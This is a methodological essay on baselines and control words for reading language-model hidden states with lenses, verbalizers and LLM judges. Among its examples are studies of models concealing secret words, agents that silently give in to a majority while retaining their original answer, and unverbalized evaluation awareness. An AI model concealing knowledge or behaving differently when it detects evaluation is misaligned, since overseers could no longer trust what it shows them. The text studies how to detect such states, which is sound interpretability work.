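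Their main measure for this test was looser in another respect, because one mention in any of four sampled descriptions counted as a match. A word that appeared in 20% of descriptions regardless of the secret would appear in at least one of four 59% of the time. To look for such words, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often each model's descriptions mentioned the other models' secrets. Most secret words appeared considerably more often for the model whose secret they were. But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", came up frequently for every model, which explains the high success rates for those two words.

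### Searching for whole solutions

A loose rule can still give strong evidence if the control shows that it rarely produces false matches. A good example is *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026). Latent reasoning models don't write out their intermediate steps. They feed the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input, six times in this study, and then answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two such methods, Coconut and CODI, and also used a model already trained by CODI's developers. They then tested whether the solution to an arithmetic problem could be read from the activations during these steps.

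In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The reference solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers took the top ten logit lens tokens at each latent position and searched backwards from the answer. Each step's inputs had to appear at earlier positions than its result. The researchers ignored the plus and multiplication signs, because these models rarely encode them, and counted a solution as found only if every step was present.

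They loosened the rule in two stages. At first, only the one reference solution counted. Then they accepted any known valid solution; each problem had between one and ten, with a median of five. Finally, they also counted numbers from the question as found, even if no readout contained them. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the success rate on correctly answered problems rose from 54% to 65% and then to 93%.

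| Test | Coconut on GPT-2 Small | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid solution, every number decoded | 65% | 8–17% |
| Any valid solution, numbers in the question also count | 93% | 65–71% |

For the other three models, the last change accounted for most of the difference. Their readouts generally contain the intermediate results but not the numbers used to compute them. A reader who saw only the strict figures would conclude that these models rarely follow the expected steps, and one who saw only the loose figures might suspect that any solution would have passed.

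The control tests whether the matches could be due to chance. For each problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe drew five solutions with the same number of steps from other problems and searched for them in the same readouts. They found at least one of the five in only 2 to 8% of cases, even with the numbers in the question allowed. The median number of valid solutions is also five, so the borrowed solutions provide about as many chances of a match. The control uses the real readouts because these models' lists are full of numbers, and a random ranking of the vocabulary would badly underestimate how often a 10 or a 20 appears. The success rate was 65 to 93% for valid solutions and at most 8% for borrowed ones, which is good evidence that the readouts reflect the problem at hand.

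The control is still somewhat easier to beat than it looks. A valid solution is built mostly from the numbers in the question, so most of its numbers match automatically under the looser rule. In Carmen's problem, only 30 and 40 remain to be found, because a correctly answered problem has 70 at the answer position by definition. A solution borrowed from another problem mostly uses other numbers, so far fewer of them match automatically. A tougher control would combine the question's numbers in the wrong way, for instance 10 × 8 = 80, 5 × 3 = 15 and 80 + 15 = 95.

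Problems that the models answered wrongly provide a partial check, because the valid solution gets the same free numbers in those cases. The search found the valid solution in 24 to 36% of them. But it could succeed only when the correct answer was among the top ten tokens at the answer position, which was true for 46.5 to 56.0% of the wrong answers, so the rate could not have gone much above half. The contrast with correctly answered problems is real but smaller than it appears from the raw percentages.

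Longer solutions are also matched less often. The match rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones for Coconut on GPT-2 Small, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2 Small. The final answer and the question's numbers are given, so a two-step solution usually has only one number left to find, and that number can be in any of several top-ten lists. The borrowed solutions therefore had to have the same number of steps as the originals.

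Dilgren and Wiegreffe also devised a test that needs no reference solution. They guess which calculation produced the top number at a position, change one of its inputs in the question, and check whether the top number changes to the new result. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, they confirmed a complete solution for 93% of correctly answered problems when each step needed one success in three attempts, 84% when each needed two, and 67% when each needed all three.

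### Lists of related words

When several words could express a target, researchers count matches from a list. For example, a model that doubts a statement might have "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" in its readouts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. To test whether the model still represented such statements as false, they counted how many of the top ten J-lens tokens were words for falsity. Their list has 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, plus single-token variants. They collected the Chinese words from the model's reasoning.

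At the end of the tag, the original model's top ten contained an average of 0.534 falsity words after a false statement and 0.007 after a true one. The trained model's averages were 0.013 and 0.010, respectively. If the list and its variants come to about 100 tokens, in a vocabulary of about 152,000, a randomly ranked top ten would contain an average of 0.0066 of them. The original model's average was therefore about chance level after true statements and about 80 times chance level after false ones.

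Comparing true and false statements keeps the list fixed, so the difference can't come from the words being common in general. But the list may measure something other than falsity. It includes "confusion", "confusing", "confuse" and "confused", and a strange statement might bring up such words without the model representing it as false. Scoring a second list on the same readouts would test this. The second list would have 50 words with the same number of variants, just as common in this model's readouts on ordinary text, but about something else, such as surprise or difficulty. Sutradhar and Roger compare prompts and models but not lists, so the rate for such a list is unknown. If it stayed near 0.007 after false statements, "falsity" would be a much safer label. If it rose to 0.3, the readouts would show a reaction to odd statements in general.

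The second list should come from the same source as the first. A model tends to produce the words collected from its own reasoning, so a comparison list from a dictionary would be at a disadvantage. Collecting words this way could also favour one model over another, because a list that fits how the original model expresses doubt might miss how the retrained one does. Sutradhar and Roger ruled out a related problem by fitting a new lens to each trained model, and the difference between false and true statements in the tag was still at most 0.004. But using a new lens with the old list would still miss any new words for doubt.

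*Silent Alarm* compares results from two word lists. It first counts how many times words from a list of 170 safety words appear in the top 100 at each layer. In a Qwen model with 35 layers read, a random ranking would produce about four appearances per prompt, so the presence of safety words means nothing by itself. The paper therefore compares 313 dangerous prompts with 320 harmless ones that contain alarming vocabulary, and calculates how often a dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless one. The result for Qwen3-4B was 97.3%, where guessing would give 50%. On the same prompts, a list of 47 words about complying with requests gave 49.7%. Dangerous prompts evidently don't raise the count for every list, although the two lists differ in size and weren't matched for frequency.

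Scores for loose word lists and exact words can even move in opposite directions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also scored matches to a list of words and phrases about concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", that a language model had written. They advise caution with this score because it depends on the list's exact contents. When they trained the verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B further, it named the secret word 26.4 percentage points more often on average, while its score on the concealment list fell by 9.0 points. They attribute this to the descriptions shifting from the act of concealing to the thing concealed. For Gemma 3 12B, both scores rose.

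### What strict rules miss

Strict rules have few false matches, but they can make a model look harder to read than it is. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined cases where the model answered correctly but their search failed. In one, the model appeared to add three numbers at once (36 + 46 + 40 = 122), while every reference solution used two steps. In another, the reference solution wrote 30% as 30/100, but the readouts contained only "30". In a third, the missing number was 21, and the readouts contained "210" and "2100". They conclude that their rates are lower bounds.

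That is plausible, but fixing each failure by hand would be risky. If "210" may count as 21, the same rule must apply to the borrowed solutions, and numbers with extra zeros are common in these lists. The search already makes one such allowance. It counts a multi-token number as found if the number's first non-zero integer token appears, so a "5" in the list can stand for 5 or 0.5.

Words that span several tokens cause the same difficulty. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt describing the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should think of a black hole before it answers "event horizon". In Llama 3.1 8B, the J-lens has "black" at rank 8. This is a miss under an exact rule, because no single token stands for "black hole". It is a hit if the first token is enough, but that rule can't distinguish "black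 hole" from "black coffee".

Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, is meant to score whole phrases. It takes promising first tokens from a lens and has the model complete each one into a phrase, given the original prompt. It then places each phrase in a fixed sentence and records the hidden states that follow. From these it builds a direction for the phrase and measures how well that direction agrees with the hidden state under study. It ranks phrases and single tokens together. To check these directions, they split 500 ordinary words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and tested whether the direction built from the pieces matched the J-lens direction for the whole word better than the directions for the other 499 words. It did in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, against at most 66.8% for simpler ways of combining the pieces.

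Concept Lens was tested on 2,400 prompts, each with a hidden multi-token concept. Using the J-lens, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten in at least one layer of a chosen band for 36.6% of prompts, averaged over five models. Using R-lens, a variant of the J-lens meant to work better in early layers, it did so for 54.5%. An older method that scores phrases from a fixed list reached only 21.7%, because even a list of 38,400 phrases contained just 25.7% of the targets. Concept Lens also fails mainly because it often doesn't propose the right phrase. When the researchers added that phrase by hand, the J-lens version ranked it in the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model.

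The new method brings a new source of false matches. The model sees the prompt when it completes "black", and with the correct first token it produced the full target 89.9% of the time. The candidates are therefore likely to be sensible guesses whatever the hidden state contains, and only the scoring step can show that the state favours one of them. Shuffling the ranking at random gives a success rate of at most 0.08%, but this control is too easy to beat because it treats a sensible phrase like any token in the vocabulary. A more informative control keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in the hidden state from a matching prompt about another concept. Gong and colleagues report that the ranking then shifts toward the other concept. They also placed the same remark in a sarcastic and a sincere conversation, and "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic one and 4,930th in the sincere one.

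### When a language model decides

A verbalizer's description may never contain the expected word, so many studies use a language model to judge whether the description fits. How loose a match can be depends on the judge's instructions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates descriptions of features, which are recurring patterns that another method extracts from hidden states, and compares them with reference descriptions. Its judge answers yes if the two concepts are synonyms, overlap strongly or are directly associated, or if one includes the other. Under that rule, "European countries" matches "Spain", "Portugal" and "Norway" equally well, so a verbalizer could score highly with vague descriptions that fit many features.

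Researchers can measure a judge's false-match rate by pairing each decoded description with the target from a different case, giving these pairs to the same judge with the same instructions, and counting the share it accepts. Twenty cases provide 380 mismatched pairs, though these are not independent, since each description occurs in 19 of them. The judge should see real and mismatched pairs mixed together without labels. Some of the wrong targets should also be close to the right one, because a judge that rejects photosynthesis as a match for Spain might still accept Portugal. A judge that accepts 80% of real pairs and 5% of close mismatches is useful. If it accepts 60% of the mismatches, wrong descriptions could produce most of that 80%.

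Brauer and colleagues ran very similar controls, except that their judge interpreted a list of tokens instead of comparing two descriptions. In one task, the model had to add two factual numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The judge saw the top 50 decoded tokens, but neither the prompt nor the model's answer, and had to name the two numbers being added. They counted a success if the judge's top two guesses were both correct.

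| What the researchers scored | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are the top two numeric tokens, no judge | 35.2% | 74.1% |
| Judge sees the full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Judge sees only the numeric tokens | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Judge sees the full list with the two numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |

A baseline with shuffled tokens had an accuracy of about 1%, so the judge could not succeed by guessing typical numbers. Another control removed the words in the list, such as element names. The judge then did no better than simple counting, which shows that its advantage came from those words. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects among numbers in the list rather than making them up.

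In the last row of the table, where the researchers had replaced both numbers, the judge still named the original numbers in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek V3, slightly more often than counting had found them in the intact list. Presumably it inferred 74, for example, from "tungsten", the element with that atomic number. The right baseline is therefore about 1% if the claim is that a knowledgeable reader can work out the numbers from the hidden states. If the claim is that the numbers themselves were readable, the baseline is 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for the other model. On a task with random numbers and meaningless variable names, which left the judge nothing to infer from, using the judge added almost nothing (82.6%, against 82.1% without it).

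Another option is to include mismatched candidates in the test. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the judge reads a description of a hidden state, then picks from a shuffled list the candidate account that must be true if the description is true. With four candidates, guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Vague descriptions no longer help, because they fit the wrong candidates too. But the 25% baseline holds only if the judge can't identify the right candidate without the description. Researchers can check this by running the same test with the description left blank.

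A second judge is a useful check, but agreement between judges doesn't show that either has a low false-match rate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studies how well language models find errors in texts with and without the relevant background information, which required matching free-text complaints to known errors. On one dataset, a second judge model was much stricter than the first. It counted 75% of errors as found instead of 96% for models without the background information, and 72% instead of 91% for models with it. Both rates dropped by about 20 points, while the gap between the groups hardly changed.

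Such comparisons can reverse when the matching rule changes. On another dataset in the same study, the uninformed models scored 95% and the informed ones 92% under a mechanical rule. The uninformed models came out ahead because the rule gave credit for quoting the faulty passage even if the complaint missed the error, so a model could score well by quoting a lot. When a language model did the matching, the uninformed models scored 67% and the informed ones 91%.

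### Loosen the control as well

Any loosening of the match criterion must also apply to the control. If twelve forms count as "Spain", the control word needs twelve forms that are about as common. If the first token of the target counts as a match, the first token of the control must count too. If a study takes the best of four descriptions for the target, it must do the same for the control. Any hint given to a judge must also be given for the control. When Brauer and colleagues told their judge what type of answer to look for, accuracy on the harder of two word tasks rose by up to 11 to 13 points, so a control without that hint would make the result look better than it is.

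Suppose an exact rule matches 40% of targets and 1% of control words, while a list of related words matches 70% and 35%. Using the list raises the match rate by 30 points for targets and 34 for controls, so it mostly adds noise. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe also counted numbers from the question as matches, the match rate rose by around 50 points or more for three of their models, while the rate for borrowed solutions stayed at or below 8%.

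Researchers who add accepted forms after looking at the readouts can easily forget to do the same for the control. Someone who sees "Iberia" near the top of a list may reasonably decide to count it as Spain, but may not check the control's readouts for an equivalent near miss. It is safer to choose the accepted forms using separate prompts. If that is no longer possible, the study can report results under both the original and new rules, and publish the full readouts so that others can rescore the targets and controls.

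## Baselines from other words: frequency, matched controls and shuffled targets

Researchers who treat targets and controls alike still have to choose the control words. The random ranking in the earlier sections amounts to drawing them from the whole vocabulary, so "Spain" is compared with commas, code fragments and Thai syllables. This makes the test too easy, because every lens ranks some tokens high whatever the prompt, and a model often narrows the plausible words to a small group before it singles one out.

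### Words that rank high on every prompt

All three lenses finish with the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix. In GPT-2, the normalisation rescales the vector and then adds a constant vector $b$ that the model learned in training. If $w_i$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $i$, and $v$ is the rescaled vector, the token's score is

$$s_i = w_i \cdot v + w_i \cdot b.$$

The second term is a constant, the same for every prompt. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between this constant and word frequency in the smallest GPT-2. Removing the constant moved the model's average predictions much further from the word frequencies of its training text (the divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83). In BERT, another language model, the vectors before the final step were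 nearly at right angles to the constant, so the preference for common words came from the final step and not from the hidden state. A lens that uses the final step adds the same preference to a readout from layer 5.

The effect is weaker in larger models. In the largest GPT-2, removing the constant raised the divergence only to 0.17. A commenter in the discussion thread *a global workspace in language models* similarly reported that, without the constant, the top words were rarer than the median in GPT-2 small but not in GPT-2 large. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use a normalisation that adds no constant, but their lenses still aren't neutral between words because the unembedding vectors differ in length.

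Without the constant, a score is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$w_i \cdot v = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta_i.$$

Within one readout, $\lVert v \rVert$ is the same for all tokens, so a token with a long vector can outrank one whose vector points in a better direction. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at the tokens with the longest 5% of vectors. If length were unrelated to script, 5% of each group of tokens would be among them. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 10.7% for Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.6% for tokens in Latin script and 0.14% for tokens in other scripts. In Gemma 3 12B, they were 0.9%, 5.0% and 2.4%, in the same order. A Chinese control word for "Spain" would probably have an unfair advantage in Qwen3-8B and a disadvantage in Gemma 3 12B.

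A token's score scales with the length of its vector, so a long vector raises the score when the angle is favourable and lowers it when it isn't. Scores for tokens with long vectors therefore vary more, and top-k rules favour such tokens, as the review that Anthropic solicited pointed out.

Matching control words on frequency doesn't control for the length of their vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer vectors in GPT-2, so the frequency and length biases work in opposite directions there. Zhang and colleagues correct for length by dividing each score by $\lVert w_i \rVert$. In an example from Qwen3-8B, this removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten, though they note that length explains only some errors of this kind. In a decoding study, choosing control words whose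 vectors are similar in length to the target's achieves much the same thing without altering the lens.

The preference for common words is strongest in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models and sorted the top token of each readout by its frequency in Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens, compared with about a third at the output. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the final layer. The tuned lens is trained to predict as well as it can from the hidden state, so it favors common words when that state contains little information about the context.

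A frequency baseline is strong when the target is the next token. If a third of the model's predictions are among the ten most frequent tokens, a lens that returned those ten tokens for every prompt would have a hit@10 of about 33%, compared with 0.02% for a random ranking of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens.

### A lens that won with commas

In an attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2, it did worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token. The author then kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrices and set the rest to zero. This trimmed lens did better than the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers.

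The lens scored best without decoding anything from the activations. Across the 60 test prompts, only nine different tokens came first, and all nine were generic filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries traced back to two dimensions in which GPT-2 has unusually large values. The next token in ordinary text is often a comma or a common word, so a lens that always ranks such tokens high will get good ranks on this measure.

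The author also found that the constant term $w_i \cdot b$, which both lenses share, had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting this term made both lenses' results far worse. At the first layer, the target's rank went from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the term had improved both lenses' results without determining which did better.

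This is modest evidence about the J-lens itself. The author is a self-described beginner who tested two small models, with 124 and 355 million parameters, and at first fitted the lens on only 30 passages (150 gave practically the same result). The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, one example is enough to show that a rank measure can give a good score to a lens whose top tokens are filler. Counting the distinct top tokens across prompts takes a minute and would expose such a lens.

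### How many words are in the running

Correcting for frequency and length does not solve the second problem. Suppose a model's activations encode that the Sagrada Familia prompt calls for a country, but not which one, and the lens ranks country names above all other tokens, in arbitrary order. With about 200 countries, and perhaps 300 tokens once spelling variants are included, a given token for "Spain" would be in the top 10 about 3% of the time and in the top 100 a third of the time. Those rates are over 400 times what a random ranking of 128,256 tokens would give. A researcher who searched 32 independent layers with k = 10 would find that token in at least one layer about two times out of three.

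Gupta and colleagues observed this kind of narrowing in multiple-choice questions. By the middle layers, the tuned lens ranked the letters A to D highest, and later layers only changed their order. In a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative", "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. To check that the lens had not created this pattern, the researchers moved a hidden state from the sentiment task into the computation for a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. Finding the correct letter in the top four at a middle layer is therefore no evidence that the model has found the answer, because the wrong letters are there too.

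A control rate translates into an effective number of candidates:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{\text{hit@}k \text{ of the control words}}.$$

The effective vocabulary size is the number of words at which a random ranking would produce the observed rate for control words. If countries unrelated to the prompt reach the top 100 in 4% of readouts, the effective vocabulary size for "Spain" is 100 / 0.04 = 2,500 words. This size changes with k, the layer and the kind of word, so it describes a particular test and not the model.

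### Agents that give in to a majority

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), a pre-registered study from October 2026, shows how the right kind of control changes the results. Ni and Zou tested whether a model that gives in to a wrong majority still represents the premise of its original answer. Agent 1 first completes a two-hop statement alone, for instance giving Madrid as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted agents then all say Rome, and a moderator asks Agent 1 to complete the statement again. Nobody mentions Spain or Italy. Ni and Zou use the J-lens and the logit lens to look for "Spain" at the point where the second answer begins.

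The control is the unstated entity from another fact of the same category, and it appears nowhere in the conversation. For each readout they calculate

$$\text{hit@100}(\text{original entity}) - \text{hit@100}(\text{control entity})$$

and average the result over a fixed band of layers. Both entities have the same match rule: the best rank among the first tokens of the name's content words, leaving out tokens that two of the names share. Each control is a target elsewhere in the data, so the two groups contain a similar mix of common and rare names. The match isn't perfect, because an entity that lies behind many facts is often the target but can never be the control for its own facts.

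Ni and Zou pre-registered the layers, categories and hypotheses for each model, fixing them in writing before they collected its test data. They chose these settings on a separate set of development facts that shares no entities with the test set. They had declared k = 10, but no layer of the first model, Qwen3.5-4B, met their criterion at that setting. They changed to k = 100 before any test run and kept it for all four models.

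On the first model's development data, the control entity reached the top 100 in 2 to 5% of cases. This baseline is tens of times higher than the 0.04 to 0.08% expected from a random ranking of the full vocabulary, which varies with the model's vocabulary size. It is equivalent to a random ranking of only 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. Measured against it, a hit carries 4 to 6 bits of information, compared with 10 or 11 under the random-ranking formula.

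The table shows how far the original entity's rate exceeded the control's in agents that gave in.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-E4B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that gave in | 8% | 39% | 25% | 90% |
| J-lens, k = 10 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| J-lens, k = 100 (pre-registered) | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| J-lens, k = 500 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
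| Logit lens, k = 100 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

In three of the models, the J-lens found the original entity well above the control rate. Llama's 0.03 was distinguishable from zero with 485 cases, but Ni and Zou rightly call it negligible.

The figure for Qwen3.5-4B is lower at k = 500 than at k = 100. The target's hit rate can't fall as the list gets longer, so the control's hit rate must rise by more than the target's, reaching roughly 15% or higher at k = 500. A random ranking would put the control word in the top 500 less than 0.4% of the time. Without the control, the longer list would have looked at least as good as the shorter one.

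Lengthening the list from 10 words to 100 didn't favour the target unfairly, since the control got the longer list too and the decision came before the test. But it changes the finding, because in three of the four models the original entity is ahead of others of its kind but not among the few words a reader of the list would notice.

The contrast between the lenses also depends on k. At k = 100, the logit lens seems barely able to detect the original entity. But when Ni and Zou dropped the threshold and compared ranks directly, the logit lens also ranked the original entity above the control, though only marginally for Llama and mostly outside the top 100. With the J-lens, the original entity's rank was better than the control's by factors of about 25, 3, 7 and 3.5, in the order of the table. By this measure, the J-lens still did better than the logit lens for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, tied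 with it for Qwen3.6-27B and did slightly worse for Gemma. Ni and Zou had also selected layers for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama where the J-lens did better on the development facts, so the hit@100 comparison for those two models tests only whether that advantage persists when agents give in.

A control from the same category rules out the explanation that the readout contains countries or cities in general, but not that the words "Sagrada Familia" bring up "Spain" whether or not the model works through the statement. A condition run on the development facts helps to check this second explanation. In it, a coordinator told every agent what to state regardless of its own view. The landmark and Agent 1's earlier answer were still in the prompt, but the original entity exceeded the control by only 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when agents answered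 alone. Association with words in the prompt therefore seems to explain little of the result, except perhaps in Qwen3.5-4B.

The earlier answer is another possible source, because "Madrid" in the transcript might evoke "Spain". In a pre-registered follow-up, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". Among agents that gave in, the original entity was still above the control in all four models, by 0.43, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.25. Llama's result was much clearer with its earlier answer hidden. But the results with and without the answer cover partly different cases, because hiding it raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%.

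They also looked for the entity that would make the majority's answer correct, which is Italy in the example. It exceeded the control entity by 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models. That control is a weak baseline here, because the majority has just been talking about Rome. Ni and Zou therefore added conversations in which one agent only mentioned the wrong answer before agreeing with the right one. The figures there were 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. Even so, they don't claim that the agents inferred the majority's premise. In most categories, the wrong answer fits many entities. On questions about capitals, where it fits only one, agents of just one model gave in to the majority, 14 times in total, and the difference from this second baseline was 0.02.

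A decoder also needs to be tested on cases where it should succeed. Ni and Zou first tried to read the agent's preferred letter in multiple-choice questions. They checked the method on cases where a coordinator had dictated a different letter, so the stated and preferred answers were known to differ. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so a low rate among agents that gave in could not have shown whether their preferred answers had changed.

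The study covers only facts that each model knows, 3 to 9% of the dataset, and categories where the J-lens could already read the entity when the agent answered alone. Its figures are good evidence for those cases, but they don't estimate how often the J-lens would find an arbitrary intermediate step.

### Control words for a continuous score

Control words work with scores as well as with hits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures whether Claude recognises that it is in an evaluation. The score is the average log-probability that the J-lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for a hundred unrelated concrete nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". A token's log-probability is its score minus a term that all tokens share:

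$$\log p_i = s_i - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The subtraction removes the shared term, so the measure doesn't change just because a readout is concentrated on a few words or spread over many.

Concrete nouns are not a close match for two words about invented situations. Any conversation about a novel could raise "fictional" above "guitar", as the researchers acknowledge. Scores for ordinary conversations and coding sessions with Claude centred near 1.0, so the baseline should be about 1.0 rather than zero. The highest-scoring evaluations were two to three units above that. The comparison with ordinary use supports the claim better than the comparison with nouns does.

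*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested 22 such scores in a setting with known labels. The test used a Qwen model trained to add a certain symbol to its response whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation. The paper measured how well the J-lens could predict the symbol from the hidden state just before the model begins to reason. The Anthropic version of the score had a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts, where guessing gives 0.5. The score for a longer list of evaluation words, minus the score for a list of deployment words, reached 0.717.

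The second list may have helped by cancelling whatever evaluation and deployment have in common, such as talk about AI systems. But the target words changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the control words. The 0.717 figure is also the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 positions, and some of its lead may come from picking the highest result.

### Which question each baseline answers

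It helps to imagine the score of word $w$ on prompt $p$ as a sum of three parts:

$$s_{p,w} = a_p + b_w + c_{p,w}.$$

Here $a_p$ raises or lowers every word's score on the prompt, $b_w$ is the word's usual advantage, and $c_{p,w}$, the only part of interest, is specific to this word on this prompt. Comparing several words on one prompt removes $a_p$, and comparing one word across several prompts removes $b_w$. Hits don't split exactly into such a sum, but the same reasoning applies.

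| Baseline | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-only ranking | The targets | Would one fixed list have done as well on every prompt? |
| Matched control words | The prompts and their readouts | Does the readout favour this word over others of its kind? |
| Shuffled targets | The readouts and the set of targets | Does each word go with its own prompt? |

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) argues for stating the question first when testing which input features matter to a prediction. A feature can be called irrelevant because it has no association with the outcome, because it adds nothing to the other features, or because changing it has no effect. The paper advises benchmarking methods against each other only if they test the same kind of irrelevance. The same caution applies to decoding, where beating a frequency list and beating matched control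 words are different tests of a lens.

A **frequency-only baseline** uses the same ranked list of tokens at a given layer as the readout for every prompt. To build the lists, we run the lens on several hundred unrelated passages and rank all tokens by their average score at each layer. Counting tokens in a corpus is quicker but misses the biases of the particular lens. Hit@k uses the usual match rule. This baseline can be hard to beat for next-token targets, but it will often score zero for targets such as "Spain" because punctuation and function words fill the top of the list.

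For content words, a more useful measure from the same passages is how often each target reaches the top k when the topic is unrelated. If "Spain" reaches the top k on 0.5% of passages and "book" on 12%, a hit on "book" should count for much less. Unlike an average score, this rate also reflects how much the word's score varies.

A good set of matched controls has perhaps twenty words per target, all from the target's category, with similar frequency, the same number of tokens and, if possible, unembedding vectors of similar length. "Liechtenstein" is a poor control for "Spain" if the tokenizer splits it into several tokens, because only a fragment could appear in the readout. The set should exclude words that occur in the prompt or the answer, and researchers should fix it before looking at any results. If the target and its twenty controls are all equally likely to rank first in the lens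 readout, the target will do so about 4.8% of the time. Results for close controls such as "Portugal" should be reported separately from results for distant ones such as "Japan".

Researchers can build a shuffled-target baseline by randomly reassigning the targets among the prompts while keeping every readout the same. The Sagrada Familia prompt might now get "Japan", and a prompt about Mount Fuji might get "Spain". They then calculate the success rate for the new pairs and repeat the shuffle many times. This requires no further model runs, because each readout already ranks every token. Words that are common in all the readouts will succeed about as often after the shuffle as before it, so they can't produce a difference between the real and shuffled success rates.

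### Permutation tests

The shuffles also provide a p-value. If $T$ is the real success rate, and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the rates from $B$ shuffles, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the real assignment, which is one of the possible assignments. It also prevents a p-value of zero, so with 999 shuffles the smallest possible value is 0.001.

In an invented example, a lens finds 12 of 20 targets. When the targets are shuffled among the prompts, it finds an average of 5, and 3 of 999 shuffles reach 12 or more, so p = (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. This is strong evidence that the pairing of words and prompts matters. Comparing the success rates, 60% and 25%, describes the size of the effect better than the p-value does.

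How the researcher shuffles the targets determines what the test can show. Suppose half of the prompts are about countries and half are about animals. If targets can move between the two halves, many country prompts will get animal words, and a lens that only distinguishes countries from animals will pass easily. To test a claim that the lens identifies a specific country, such as Spain, the researcher has to shuffle countries only among country prompts and animals only among animal prompts.

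Several prompts may share a target, so some shuffles will give a prompt its own word back. These shuffles should stay in the p-value calculation, because the test relies on all assignments being equally likely. When the researcher reports the average rate for wrong targets as a baseline, it is better to exclude any prompt paired with its own word. Prompts with the same target should be shuffled together, because they aren't independent evidence.

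*Silent Alarm* makes a related comparison, applying the same word lists to prompts that differ in how dangerous they are. It resamples whole prompts to calculate uncertainty because the tokens within one readout are strongly correlated. A permutation test for this design would shuffle the "dangerous" and "harmless" labels among the 633 prompts.

Searching over layers needs an extra step. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the best one, each shuffle must have the same opportunity. Let $T_\ell$ be the real success rate at layer $\ell$, and $T_{b,\ell}$ the rate at that layer in shuffle $b$. The test compares the largest values:

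$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_\ell T_{b,\ell} \ge \max_\ell T_\ell\}}{B + 1}.$$

Each shuffle has to use the same assignment of targets at all layers, so that neighbouring layers with nearly identical readouts also have nearly identical shuffled success rates. The calculation then accounts for the overlap between layers without an estimate of how many independent guesses they amount to. The random-ranking formula would need that estimate to account for the overlap.

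Suppose the 12 hits in the example came from the best of 32 layers. Only 3 of the 999 shuffles reached 12 at that layer, but 41 might reach 12 at some layer, which would raise the p-value from 0.004 to 0.042. If chance rates differ a lot between layers, the maximum will mostly come from the layers where false hits are common. Subtracting each layer's average hit count over the shuffles from its hit count, then dividing by the standard deviation over the shuffles, makes the layers comparable.

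Pass@k can use the best layer for each target separately, so the researcher has to find each shuffled target's best rank over the same layers and positions before calculating the success rate. The maximum can also cover other choices, such as several lenses, values of k or word lists. For the 22 evaluation-awareness scores at 11 positions, each shuffle of the labels would produce 242 median AUCs, and the researcher would compare the largest with 0.717.

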